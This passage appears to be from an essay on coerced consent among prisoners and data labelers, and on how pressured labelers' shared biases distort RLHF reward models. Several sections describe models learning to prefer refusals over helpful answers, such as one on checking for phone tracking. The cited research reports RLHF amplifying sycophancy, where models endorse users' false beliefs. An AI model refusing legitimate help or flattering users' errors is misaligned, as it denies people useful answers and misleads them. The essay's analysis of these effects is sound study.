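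All 55 interviewees had joined, so the interviews can't show how many people such pressure kept out. If officers discourage 40 of 100 interested prisoners and 30 of those 40 stay out, 70 prisoners will take part. Researchers who interview all 70 will find that officers discouraged ten of them, or 14%, compared with 40% of all interested prisoners.

The interviews also show that someone can feel uncoerced and still have little choice. Forty-six of the 55 said they enrolled because they had few alternatives in prison or were dissatisfied with the treatment offered there. Nearly a quarter felt desperate, very scared or extremely worried about what would happen if their illness went untreated. Keramet Reiter, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this could amount to coercion, because prisoners whose basic needs go unmet may have no other way to meet them. Christopher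 kept to the standard account, in which coercion requires a threat, and saw exploitation as the real concern.

Reiter and Christopher agree about what the prisoners said but disagree about whether a lack of alternatives is enough to make a choice involuntary, as Olsaretti holds. Interviewing more people wouldn't settle that. Christopher also told Evans that his team had not tested whether the prisoners fully understood the studies, so their answers are at most evidence that they consented voluntarily.

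### Payment for joining real clinical trials

Experiments can test the effect of money more directly. In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) randomly varied how much patients were paid to join two real trials. One trial compared ways to help people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested a program to get hospital patients walking. The table shows how many agreed to join.

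| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 22% | 36% for $200 | 47% for $500 |
| Walking (642 people) | 45% | 48% for $100 | 43% for $300 |

Payment more than doubled enrollment in the smoking trial but made no clear difference in the walking trial. People can sensibly accept a burden for $500 that they would refuse for nothing, so higher enrollment doesn't prove undue inducement. To test for it, Halpern and colleagues asked patients to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale and checked whether payment made them less sensitive to that risk. If it did, payment would mostly attract patients who thought the trial was risky, and their enrollment rate would approach that of patients who saw little risk.

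They found no evidence of this in either trial. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the trial or how coerced they felt. The money did not particularly attract people with low incomes either.

To rule out undue inducement, however, Halpern and colleagues had to decide how large an effect would count. They set the limit at a twofold change in the odds. Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) illustrate this limit in an editorial on the trials, *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?* Suppose that without payment, 40% of people who see little risk enroll, but only 25% of those who see a high risk. The odds of enrolling are then 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, so perceiving a high risk halves them. If 40% of both groups enroll when there is a payment, the money has canceled that effect, and the change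 is exactly twofold. If the 25% figure had been 26%, the change would have been just within the limit.

Ngo and colleagues argue that where to set the limit is an ethical question that no trial can answer. Physician's Weekly reports that Halpern's team could have used limits as low as 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial and still reached the same conclusion. In the editorial's example, a limit of 1.6 corresponds to a drop from 40% to about 29%. The trials are therefore evidence against a large distortion but do not rule out a smaller one.

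They also provide little evidence about dangerous work. Nearly half the people in the smoking trial thought it carried risks, but fewer than 10% did in the walking trial, so payment had little perceived risk to obscure there. Halpern and colleagues recommended looser limits on payment only for low-risk trials and called for tests in riskier ones.

*Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (Benson, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed the same data. Payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrollment between Black and White patients. That is probably good for medical research, because doctors need to know whether treatments work for everyone. It would be less welcome if higher pay for reading death threats mainly drew in people from disadvantaged groups.

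### Higher pay as a warning

Generous pay can also make people more cautious. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London et al., 2010) reports three online experiments that varied the payment for potentially risky studies and measured people's interest in joining and how risky they thought the studies were. Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that people considered the better-paid studies riskier and thought more carefully about the information they were given.

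This is evidence against undue inducement, although the participants only said whether they would be interested. Halpern and colleagues found no significant effect of payment on perceived risk in their real trials, perhaps because patients got better information from the consent forms than from the size of the payment.

Labelers often get less information than trial patients, so they may rely more on pay to judge the risk. A bonus for explicit material, like Sama's, could alert them to the danger. But if people read high pay as a sign of danger, they may also read low pay as a sign of safety. A firm that pays $8 a day for reading about murders could then make the job look harmless. Hiding the bonus from applicants, as one task designer suggested, would remove a useful clue.

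### How payment changes what people want to know

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) tested whether money makes people look for reasons to say yes. Ambuehl offered 671 students at US universities either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. The students knew that chance decided between the two amounts, so they couldn't take $30 as a sign that the insects were especially unpleasant.

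Before deciding whether to accept an offer, 400 of the students chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The share who chose the encouraging video rose from 81% at $3 to 89% at $30. The higher payment raised the share of offers accepted from 38% to 71% among students who could choose a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who saw no video. The videos may have strengthened the effect of the money, though the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

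So money biased the search for information, as ethicists had feared. Ambuehl then examined whether it led to worse decisions. After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then name the lowest payment for which they would eat them. A student who had accepted $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. By this measure, about a fifth of decisions at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

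Ambuehl's estimates imply that total losses at $3 were more than four times total gains, while at $30 gains were almost 11 times losses. The original offer might have influenced the prices students named later, so Ambuehl also made estimates that corrected for this and for random error in the answers. In the least favorable of these, gains at $30 were still about 1.6 times losses. A rule that capped payment at $3 would have banned the $30 offer while still allowing the $3 offer, where losses exceeded gains.

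Looking for encouragement can make sense when the pay is high, because someone who wrongly refuses gives up $30 rather than $3. That makes it worth checking whether the insects are tolerable. At $3, it is more useful to learn about the drawbacks.

In another experiment, 58 students in Germany were offered between €20 and €80 to take a 50% risk of losing €100. They first chose one of two computerized advisers. The bold adviser recommended every safe gamble and half of the losing ones. Out of 100 gambles, it would recommend 50 safe ones and 25 losing ones, so a gamble it recommended had a two-thirds chance of being safe. The cautious adviser warned against every losing gamble and half of the safe ones.

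When the payment rose from €30 or less to €70 or more, the share choosing the bold adviser increased from 30% to 47%. The students' average estimate of the chance of success also rose, from 49% to 57%, though the true average was 50%. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that money can distort judgment. But the share of mistaken decisions rose only slightly from just under 20%, while the gains from good decisions grew considerably. Ambuehl found no case for capping payment in further tests with 348 people, including one in which the payment came immediately but any loss came three months later.

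Ambuehl follows the usual view that an offer can't be an undue inducement if someone with undistorted judgment would accept it. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (January 2026) argues that a large payment is also undue if people who don't want to take part find it irresistible, even if they judge the risks correctly. Ambuehl's experiments don't test this, because few students need $30 badly enough to find it irresistible. Capping pay would do little for someone like Esther, who already can't refuse $8. The paper's case for small payments also concerns money added to attract participants, which it distinguishes from compensation for their time and effort. A labeler's wage is mostly compensation, so the argument doesn't easily justify keeping it low.

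### What people mean when they say they felt free

People can feel free to choose even when their circumstances leave them little choice. In *Examining Perceived Coercion in Drug Treatment Courts*, 85 people entering two Massachusetts courts that offer supervised treatment reported little coercion on average. In *Eye to Eye*, a study of other drug courts, the overwhelming majority of participants said they had entered mainly to avoid prison. The studies covered different people, but their findings are compatible, because someone can regard treatment as their own decision and still have chosen it to avoid prison.

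People may also adapt to having few options. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* describes a 1968 study in which doctors, lawyers and other professionals were more reluctant than prisoners to join research involving pathogens or toxins. The prisoners said taking part gave them a protected position in the prison and connected them with doctors who cared about them. A prisoner who seldom meets anyone kind could sincerely say he was glad to volunteer, but his answer would partly reflect how badly the prison treated him.

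This is no reason to ignore what prisoners say. In *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research*, a woman in a focus group insisted, "Whether I participate in this study is my decision". If researchers dismissed every such statement as adaptation, no prisoner could show that she had chosen freely. It is more useful to ask a prisoner what would happen if she refused, and then check her answer.

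People who refused could help answer that question, but researchers seldom interview them. Charles Lidz, who worked with Christopher on the interviews, acknowledges in The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?* that their sample was biased because everyone in it had consented. He estimates that only about 15 of the 800 to 900 interviews his team has done across all its research were with people who had refused to join a study.

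For *An exploration of reported food intake among inmates who gained body weight*, researchers in Canadian prisons first called inmates at random over a loudspeaker, and the vast majority refused to take part. When the researchers asked for volunteers instead, about half of the eligible inmates came forward. Confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from collecting data on the others. The many refusals still suggest that these inmates could say no, which interviews with participants alone could not have shown.

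The prisoners Christopher interviewed had also joined unusually well-supervised studies, vetted by university ethics boards, the prison system's own board and the federal office for research protections. Reiter, by contrast, examined official letters about violations in prison research and found a surprising number every year. She also mentions a case in Texas in which courts effectively sentenced people to an experimental drug treatment. The interviews show that careful researchers can recruit in prison without prisoners feeling coerced, but they can't show whether this holds without such oversight.

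### How far the results apply to labeling

In their payment experiments, neither Halpern nor Ambuehl found that larger payments worsened people's decisions enough to justify a cap. Unless labelers react very differently, task designers' fear of undue inducement, that higher pay would tempt vulnerable people to ignore a warning, is a poor reason to pay labelers less. Low pay carries its own risk. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which discusses research in Kenya, explains that researchers can keep payments down by working where people have few other sources of cash, a practice known as "ethics dumping". An outsourcing firm can do the same when it chooses where to open an office.

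The experiments are much less informative about whether someone can leave a job, because a labeler who quits may lose the household's whole income, while a patient who turned down $500 from Halpern's team still had the same income as before.

Harmful content also affects people gradually. Ambuehl's students could reconsider right after touching the insects, and the experience was over that day. A labeler may find the first hundred messages tolerable and start having nightmares after the ten-thousandth. Someone who understood the job and felt free to refuse it when hired may feel trapped months later, so a single questionnaire at hiring would miss the change.

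Commercial labelers also usually have no ethics board, and the person who tells them they can refuse may need them to finish the day's queue. The low rates of coercion reported in prison research therefore give little reason to expect similar rates in an outsourcing firm, and even less reason to expect them in a prison that earns money from each hour of labeling.

### A study of labelers' consent

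Suppose an outsourcing firm is about to offer 800 people a job labeling violent messages. Independent researchers could get the full list from the firm and contact everyone on it in confidence, including those who refuse the job or soon quit. They could spend as much time with people who declined to answer as with those who answered, so that managers couldn't tell who had cooperated.

The researchers would first ask people to explain in their own words what the messages contain, how the work might affect them and what happens if they stop. Then they would ask about specific pressures, since someone who denies being "coerced" may still mention a recruiter who threatened to withhold other work. *Developing an index to measure the voluntariness of consent to research* (Dugosh, Festinger and colleagues, 2014) describes such a questionnaire for people with drug problems in the criminal justice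 system. Focus groups with these people revealed new sources of pressure. Focus groups with labelers might identify others, such as debts, visas, school placements and relatives who depend on the wage.

A random half of the 800 applicants would also be offered the option of labeling harmless text for the same pay. If 360 of the 400 people without this option accepted the violent work (90%), compared with 120 of the 400 with it (30%), then about 60% of applicants would be taking the violent work only because the firm offered them nothing else at that wage. This would show how much the firm relied on people having no better offer, even if nearly all of them said they felt free. It wouldn't prove that their consent was invalid, because patients can validly consent to an operation even though most would prefer a pill.

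To test for undue inducement, the researchers could randomly add a bonus to some offers and see whether perceived risk deterred fewer of the people offered the bonus, as Halpern and colleagues did. They would recruit only people the firm already planned to approach, and no one would lose an option or earn less than the firm's usual wage.

After a week, three months and a year, the researchers would ask each labeler the lowest daily wage they would accept to continue, and offer them a real transfer to harmless work at the same pay. Someone who would have accepted $7 at the start but wants $15 after three months, while still earning $8, has probably stayed because they would lose too much by leaving. The researchers would also follow up with people who had refused or quit, to find out whether they had lost other work as a result. Sama refused to allow a survey of its staff, which suggests that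 some firms would not agree to any of this voluntarily, but an AI developer could require it in the contract.

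## How a distorted label changes what a model learns

The pressures that keep labelers in a job may also change some of their answers. The effect on the model depends mainly on whether those answers change in the same direction.

### Learning scores from comparisons

To turn labelers' choices between answers into a reward model's scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

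P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that choices reveal only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

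The formula allows for some inconsistency, since people sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, also assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random. Neither allowance covers mistakes that favor one kind of answer. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, therefore add a distortion, d, to each comparison:

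P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + d)).

When d is zero, this is the ordinary formula. When d is strongly negative, the labeler will probably choose B even if A is much better.

### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to find out whether her former husband is tracking her phone. Answer A explains how to check. Answer B refuses because the question mentions tracking. If A's score should be 2 points higher than B's, careful labelers will choose A 88% of the time.

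Now suppose the labelers are tired and click the wrong button one time in five. They choose A only about 73% of the time (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%). The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it learns a difference of about 1 point instead of 2. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the original 88% by subtracting 20 percentage points from 73% and dividing by 0.6. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a similar correction into training. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by one minus twice the error rate, so it fails when half the labels are wrong, at which point they contain no information.

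Even random mistakes make a model worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test that compared a language model trained on randomly reversed labels with one trained on the original labels. With 10% of labels reversed, the model won 45.9% of the comparisons, and with 30% reversed it won 34.5%. More data can make up for some of this. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and learning followed the same trend as without the noise but probably needed more labeled comparisons. Mistakes from real fatigue may also be less evenly spread than these simulated ones. If labelers lose concentration mostly on violent messages, the model will learn its weakest preferences about violence.

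A shared bias does a different kind of damage, because it can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers. Alert labelers might believe the client will reject their work if they favor any answer that explains tracking. If this fear shifts the learned difference by −3, it becomes −1 instead of 2. Labelers now choose the helpful answer only 27% of the time, and the reward model ranks the refusal above it. Hiring ten times as many labelers under the same conditions would make the estimate of −1 more precise but would not move it back toward 2.

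The developer can't detect this from the choices alone. The choices are equally consistent with the refusal really being 1 point better and with it being 2 points worse while fear adds 3. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that we can't separate what people want from their biases by observing their behavior, even if we favor the simplest explanation. We also need some assumption about what counts as reasonable behavior.

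Corrections exist for special cases. Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true scores if only a small share of comparisons are distorted. That may hold for a few malicious labelers but not for a whole workforce that fears rejection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tests a harder case, with three biased answers for every unbiased one. Standard training gave the right answer about 2% of the time on one dataset and 10% on another. A method that varied the weight it gave the feedback raised these figures to 67.6% and 49.2%. But the researchers could see that the correction worked because they knew the right answers. A developer asking labelers what a decent reply would be often has no such answers to check against.

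### When five labelers make the same mistake

Suppose five labelers vote on each message and each is wrong on 20% of messages. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same message, which happens about 5.8% of the time. With 25 labelers, the majority's error rate falls to about 0.04%. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews the mathematical results behind this "wisdom of crowds", which holds only in suitable circumstances.

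If one pressure makes all five labelers err on the same 20% of messages, the majority label is wrong on all of them, and adding more labelers under the same pressure doesn't fix the errors. The table also includes a mixed case, in which all five err together on 10% of messages and make independent mistakes on the rest.

| Errors | Each labeler wrong | Two labelers agree | Majority of five wrong |
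|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 68% | 5.8% |
| Half shared | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Agreement among labelers rises as the majority label becomes less accurate, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the most biased of the three datasets.

Majority voting can fail to correct mislabeling even when labelers don't influence one another. If fear gives each labeler an independent 60% chance of mislabeling a message about tracking, a majority of five will mislabel about 68% of those messages. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about comparisons, where a consistent shift survives averaging even when labelers answer independently.

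Correlation between labelers also makes the data less informative than its size suggests. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and their answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. Nobody has measured this correlation among labelers who compare chatbot answers, so the real loss could be much smaller.

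### How training can enlarge a small bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also trace a small bias through training. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labelers under strain are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting one. If strained labelers provide a fifth of the labels, that answer wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, and its score rises by about 0.12 relative to the other's.

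When the chat model trains on these scores, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the idealized version of this training, the bias multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise by 13% if λ is 1 and more than triple if λ is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often strain shifts real labels or by how much.

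The evidence for the amplification itself is better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a different bias, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. For each question, they gave public reward models 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. The experiment supports the prediction that selecting for a biased score strengthens the bias, but it didn't test where the reward models' bias came from.

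### When a model produces the next labels

A model trained on labelers' choices can also judge new pairs of answers. If it always chooses the higher-scoring answer, it removes random mistakes. The tired labelers chose the helpful answer about tracking 73% of the time, and the fearful labelers chose the refusal equally often. Such a model, trained on either group's choices, would always choose the answer that group chose more often. A second model trained on the first model's labels would get no information about the labelers who had disagreed.

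*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this problem with a biased "teacher" that labels data for another model. The more biased the teacher, the more of its labels disagree with the true preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a bias could pass from model to model without human involvement, which would make its origin harder to trace.

But replacing labelers with a model could also prevent these distortions. A model that judges answers by written rules isn't subject to financial pressure or distress, and Shapira and colleagues see such methods as a way to avoid inheriting labelers' biases. Whether this works depends on how the model learned to interpret the rules. If its training included choices made by fearful labelers, it might apply a rule against helping stalkers to answers that explain how to find a tracker.

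### From working conditions to labels

Working conditions could affect labels through several mechanisms, some of which cause random mistakes and others a shared bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, instructions and the design of the labeling screen among the reasons people's judgments vary. The table shows the direction, if any, in which each mechanism would push labels.

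| Route | What might happen | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Some people decline the job or never hear of it | None, without knowing who is missing |
| Guessing what the client wants | Labelers report what they think is the client's view | Toward that view |
| Fear of rejected work | Labelers avoid whichever mistake costs them more | Toward "harmful" if missing a threat costs more, "harmless" if a false alarm does |
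| Haste and fatigue | Labelers misread messages or judge by appearance | None for misreading; otherwise toward long, confident answers |
| Numbing by exposure | Violent messages seem less shocking | Toward "harmless" |
| Deliberate carelessness | Labelers click without reading | None if they click at random |
| Use of a chatbot | Labelers copy its judgments | Toward the chatbot's own biases |

Fear of rejection can change a label without changing what the labeler believes. Suppose Esther thinks there is a 30% chance that the client would call a message a threat. She loses $1 if she misses a threat and 10 cents if she raises a false alarm. On average, marking the message "harmless" would cost her 30 cents and marking it "threat" would cost her 7 cents, so she marks it as a threat even though she thinks it probably isn't one. Everyone paid under this rule has the same incentive, so the rule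 biases their labels in the same direction.

Labelers may also guess what a client wants because they have no firm opinion of their own. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no settled view on, partly to be cooperative. They add that time pressure encourages snap judgments. A labeler who depends on the client for income has another reason to cooperate.

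Numbing is harder to predict than the table suggests. One labeler may stop noticing threats after months of violent messages, while another with PTSD may start to see them everywhere. If equal numbers react each way, the average label won't change, even though both groups have been affected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained labelers will favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, mostly in conversations about distress, but they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for this yet. An exhausted labeler might just as plausibly lose patience with comforting answers.

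Careless labelers could introduce a shared bias if they use chatbots. When 50 labelers click at random, their mistakes largely cancel out, but if they all paste the messages into the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes. The developer may then think it has 50 human opinions when all the labels came from one chatbot.

### Why quality checks can reward compliance

To catch careless labelers, clients often mix in messages they have already labeled. This works well when the client's answers are right, because someone who clicks at random between two options will match only about half of them. But the check can remove good labelers when those answers are wrong.

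Suppose a client labels 100 test messages and wrongly counts every slur as hate speech, including those in 30 messages where members of a group use them affectionately among themselves. A labeler who judges all 100 messages correctly agrees with the client on 70, while one who has guessed the client's rule agrees on all 100. If the firm fires everyone who scores below 75%, it loses the more accurate labeler. The remaining labelers then agree with the client and with one another. A later test that uses their labels would miss the problem too, because test data from the same labelers contains the same bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out.

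A project can screen labelers without relying on the client's answers by checking whether they give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of whom to remove matters a great deal. The result doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better, and a consistency check wouldn't catch a labeler who always marks tracking questions as dangerous out of fear.

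A client could limit its tests to messages with clear answers, such as explicit death threats, and have independent people check those answers. It could also pay labelers in full when they disagree with the client on contested messages. The tests would still catch random clicking, and labelers would not have a financial reason to hide their views.

### Whose judgment counts as an error

The examples so far have assumed that we know the right label. For moral judgments, the right label depends partly on why the developer asked. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or, as representatives of the public, exercise some authority over how the system should behave.

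Testing labelers against the client's answers fits the first role, in which a labeler who disagrees with the client is wrong by definition. OpenAI's researchers openly wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chat model, to "our preferences", and when selecting labelers they counted agreement below 75% against applicants. But if the client wants to know what the public finds offensive, the same test removes the evidence the client is looking for. If labelers are supposed to represent the public, their authority depends on their independence, which both the test and the fear of losing pay take away.

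A moral judgment is not wrong just because a poor person or a prisoner made it. Suppose a prisoner's sister asks a chatbot how her brother should report an officer who has threatened him. One answer suggests complaining to the prison's governor, and another suggests contacting an outside lawyer first. Most labelers might prefer the official complaint, while former prisoners might choose the lawyer because they have seen officers punish people who complained. If the developer dismissed the former prisoners' choices as the product of distorted thinking, it would lose the judgments of the people who know the danger best.

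Excluding poor people and prisoners would therefore create its own bias. But a developer that wants to represent the public shouldn't hire mostly prisoners to save money. Even a representative group can lose its minority views when the majority decides every label, a problem that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes in earlier research. The labels may not show whether a dissenter has a different view or has made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that with only three labelers per post, a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

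Researchers can find distortion more fairly by comparing a worker's judgments under pressure with those the same worker would make when rested, safe and certain of being paid. This shows the effect of pressure without assuming that a richer person's judgment is correct. It doesn't always show which answer is better, since someone who has read hundreds of threats may recognize a subtle one that a fresh reader would miss. For factual questions, such as whether a message names a victim, researchers can check the message itself.

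### A randomized test of working conditions

Comparing labelers in Nairobi with office workers in Texas wouldn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the two groups differ in who they are, how they work and perhaps what instructions they receive. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning working conditions and instructions.

Researchers could recruit 800 people in one city, 400 who depend on the job for food and rent and 400 who could live comfortably without it. They would tell everyone what the material contains and let anyone stop. A random half of each group would receive guaranteed pay, and the other half would lose pay for rejected work, as under the firm's usual rules. Within each of these four groups, researchers would tell a random half to use their own judgment and the rest to apply the client's written policy. All eight groups of 100 would judge the same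 pairs of answers.

The table shows invented results for people who used their own judgment. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which they preferred a refusal.

| Labelers | Guaranteed pay | Pay depends on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Could live without the job | 40% | 45% |
| Depend on the job | 50% | 70% |

Comparing comfortable people with guaranteed pay to poor people who could lose theirs would show a 30-point gap. In the table, 10 points of that gap are the difference between the groups when both feel secure, and the other 20 are the effect of the pay rule on poor people, who depend on the job. The same rule has only a 5-point effect on comfortable people. Researchers can't assign poverty at random, so the 10-point difference might reflect age or experience as well as income, but it isn't an error. If this difference disappeared among people who applied the client's policy, that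 would suggest the two groups understood the rules equally well but had different views of their own.

The researchers would also have to keep track of people who quit. If those who dislike refusals are the first to leave when the firm rejects their work, the remaining labelers will seem to favor refusals even if nobody has changed their mind. The researchers could detect this by having everyone judge a set of pairs before the pay rules take effect. Labelers who share an office might also warn one another about rejections, so the researchers may need to assign each team a single rule and recruit many teams.

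The effects of violent material are harder to study ethically, because researchers shouldn't give people months of disturbing messages just to see whether they become numb. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing judgments under neutral and stressful conditions, but they warn that such studies could retraumatize people and would need ethical review. A safer design would start with people who already do the work and move a random half of them to harmless material for a month, at the same pay. Both halves would then judge the same test messages. In a prison, researchers could improve pay or guarantee the right to refuse in some workshops before others, in random order. This would measure the effect of better pay or the right to refuse, but not of imprisonment itself.

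Finally, the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels and use it to train a copy of the same chat model. A 20-point difference between labelers could shrink if the reward model mostly learned from clearer cases, or grow if the chat model learned to exploit it.

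## Studies of whether working conditions change labelers' judgments

No published experiment appears to have coerced labelers, or taken away their right to refuse, and then measured how they judged threats, hate speech or chatbot answers. None seems to have tested how pay or the fear of having work rejected affects such judgments either. The evidence is indirect. Some experiments changed other conditions while people labeled hate speech, and others varied pay on tasks such as proofreading. Psychologists have also studied obedience, poverty and repeated exposure to hate, mostly in people who weren't labeling anything.

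Existing datasets can't easily fill this gap, because they seldom record how people worked. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include the time of each judgment but usually leave out what the labeler had just been reading, how heavy the workload was and whether they had taken breaks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a system that hands some tweets to a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. Its dataset contains 24,783 labeled tweets but no record of how any labeler's accuracy changed, so the paper uses a simulated expert who improves at first and then grows tired.

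### Hate-speech labels under changed conditions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language, randomly assigning them to one of five conditions that differed only in the labeling screen. Some screens asked about both at once, while others separated the two questions. The share of tweets that people marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. Models trained separately on the labels from each version also made different predictions.

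This is rare evidence that a labeling condition can affect a trained model, although the models were small classifiers, not chat models. Beck and colleagues (2024) later found that people's judgments also depended on the order in which they saw the tweets. *Who and What?* (2026), which analyzes how labelers' characteristics and a text's wording affect labels, lists the screen and the order among the influences it doesn't account for. If rearranging two questions can change what a classifier learns, the fear of losing a day's pay might too, but these experiments don't show how large that effect would be or in which direction it would push the labels.

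For *Activating the Annotator* (October 2026), Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ten ambiguous posts each about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating the posts, 60 of them read a short scenario, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own experience. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could reread while labeling. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps. The table compares the two groups' ratings. Its last row comes from the written reasons of 24 participants.

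| Result | No conversation | Conversation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Ratings of "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Reasons that relied on the literal wording alone | 40.8% | 12.5% |

About ten extra minutes of preparation was associated with a noticeable change in what people called harmful. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. But people who had the conversation also disagreed with one another more, which would be surprising if it had simply taught them the expected answer. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts that people from different backgrounds were likely to read differently.

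Unlike coerced labelers, these participants earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour and could withdraw at any time. The study measured only their labels, not the behavior of a model trained on them. Still, it suggests that a client can influence harm ratings without changing the posts or the rating scale, and Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use the procedure to manufacture the labels they want.

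### Pay and the fear of rejected work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an influential study in which Mechanical Turk workers put traffic-camera images in order or solved word puzzles at different rates of pay. Those paid at higher rates did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

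Later tests gave mixed results. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article. Everyone could earn 50 cents. People who also got an unconditional $1 bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those who got none. A $1 bonus that depended on finding enough errors led to the same improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions had already shown people how much work the client expected.

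The size of a bonus may matter less than whether it changes. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* describes two experiments in which a larger bonus did not by itself improve effort or quality. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, both rose if the second task paid a larger bonus than the first and fell if it paid a smaller one. A labeler who loses a bonus, as many of Sama's workers did when the OpenAI project ended, might therefore work less carefully than one who never had a bonus.

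The proofreading experiment also tested the effect of fear of rejection. When a client on Mechanical Turk rejected a task, the worker got no pay for it and a worse approval rating. Ho and colleagues guaranteed half of the workers payment if they found at least one error. Among people who got no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Insecurity may have made people work harder, or people may have taken the guarantee to mean that the client would be satisfied with very little.

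This result counts against the idea that financial pressure always makes labels worse. However, whether a word is misspelled has a correct answer, and people who read more carefully find more errors. A labeler choosing between two replies to a man looking for his former wife might spend the extra effort guessing which reply the client prefers.

An older experiment shows how pay can reward this kind of guessing. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared ways of motivating people on Mechanical Turk, and those whose pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers did best. According to the researchers' figures, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), people without a special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and penalizing workers for disagreeing with others added almost half a correct answer. The improvement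 makes sense for factual questions, since most people are often right about them. On a moral question, the same penalty would give a labeler with an unusual but sincere view a reason to hide it.

More recent experiments have found that incentives have little effect on performance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people used AI suggestions to extract figures on greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Common performance incentives did not affect the quality of their work. People were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort, so a firm that pays labelers to check machine labels could bias the results by making it quicker to accept a label than to change it. In a field experiment with more than 5,500 crowdworkers, Adena and Janowska-Widomska found that automated praise made people more satisfied with the job, but neither the praise nor describing pay as something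 they could lose had much effect on their performance.

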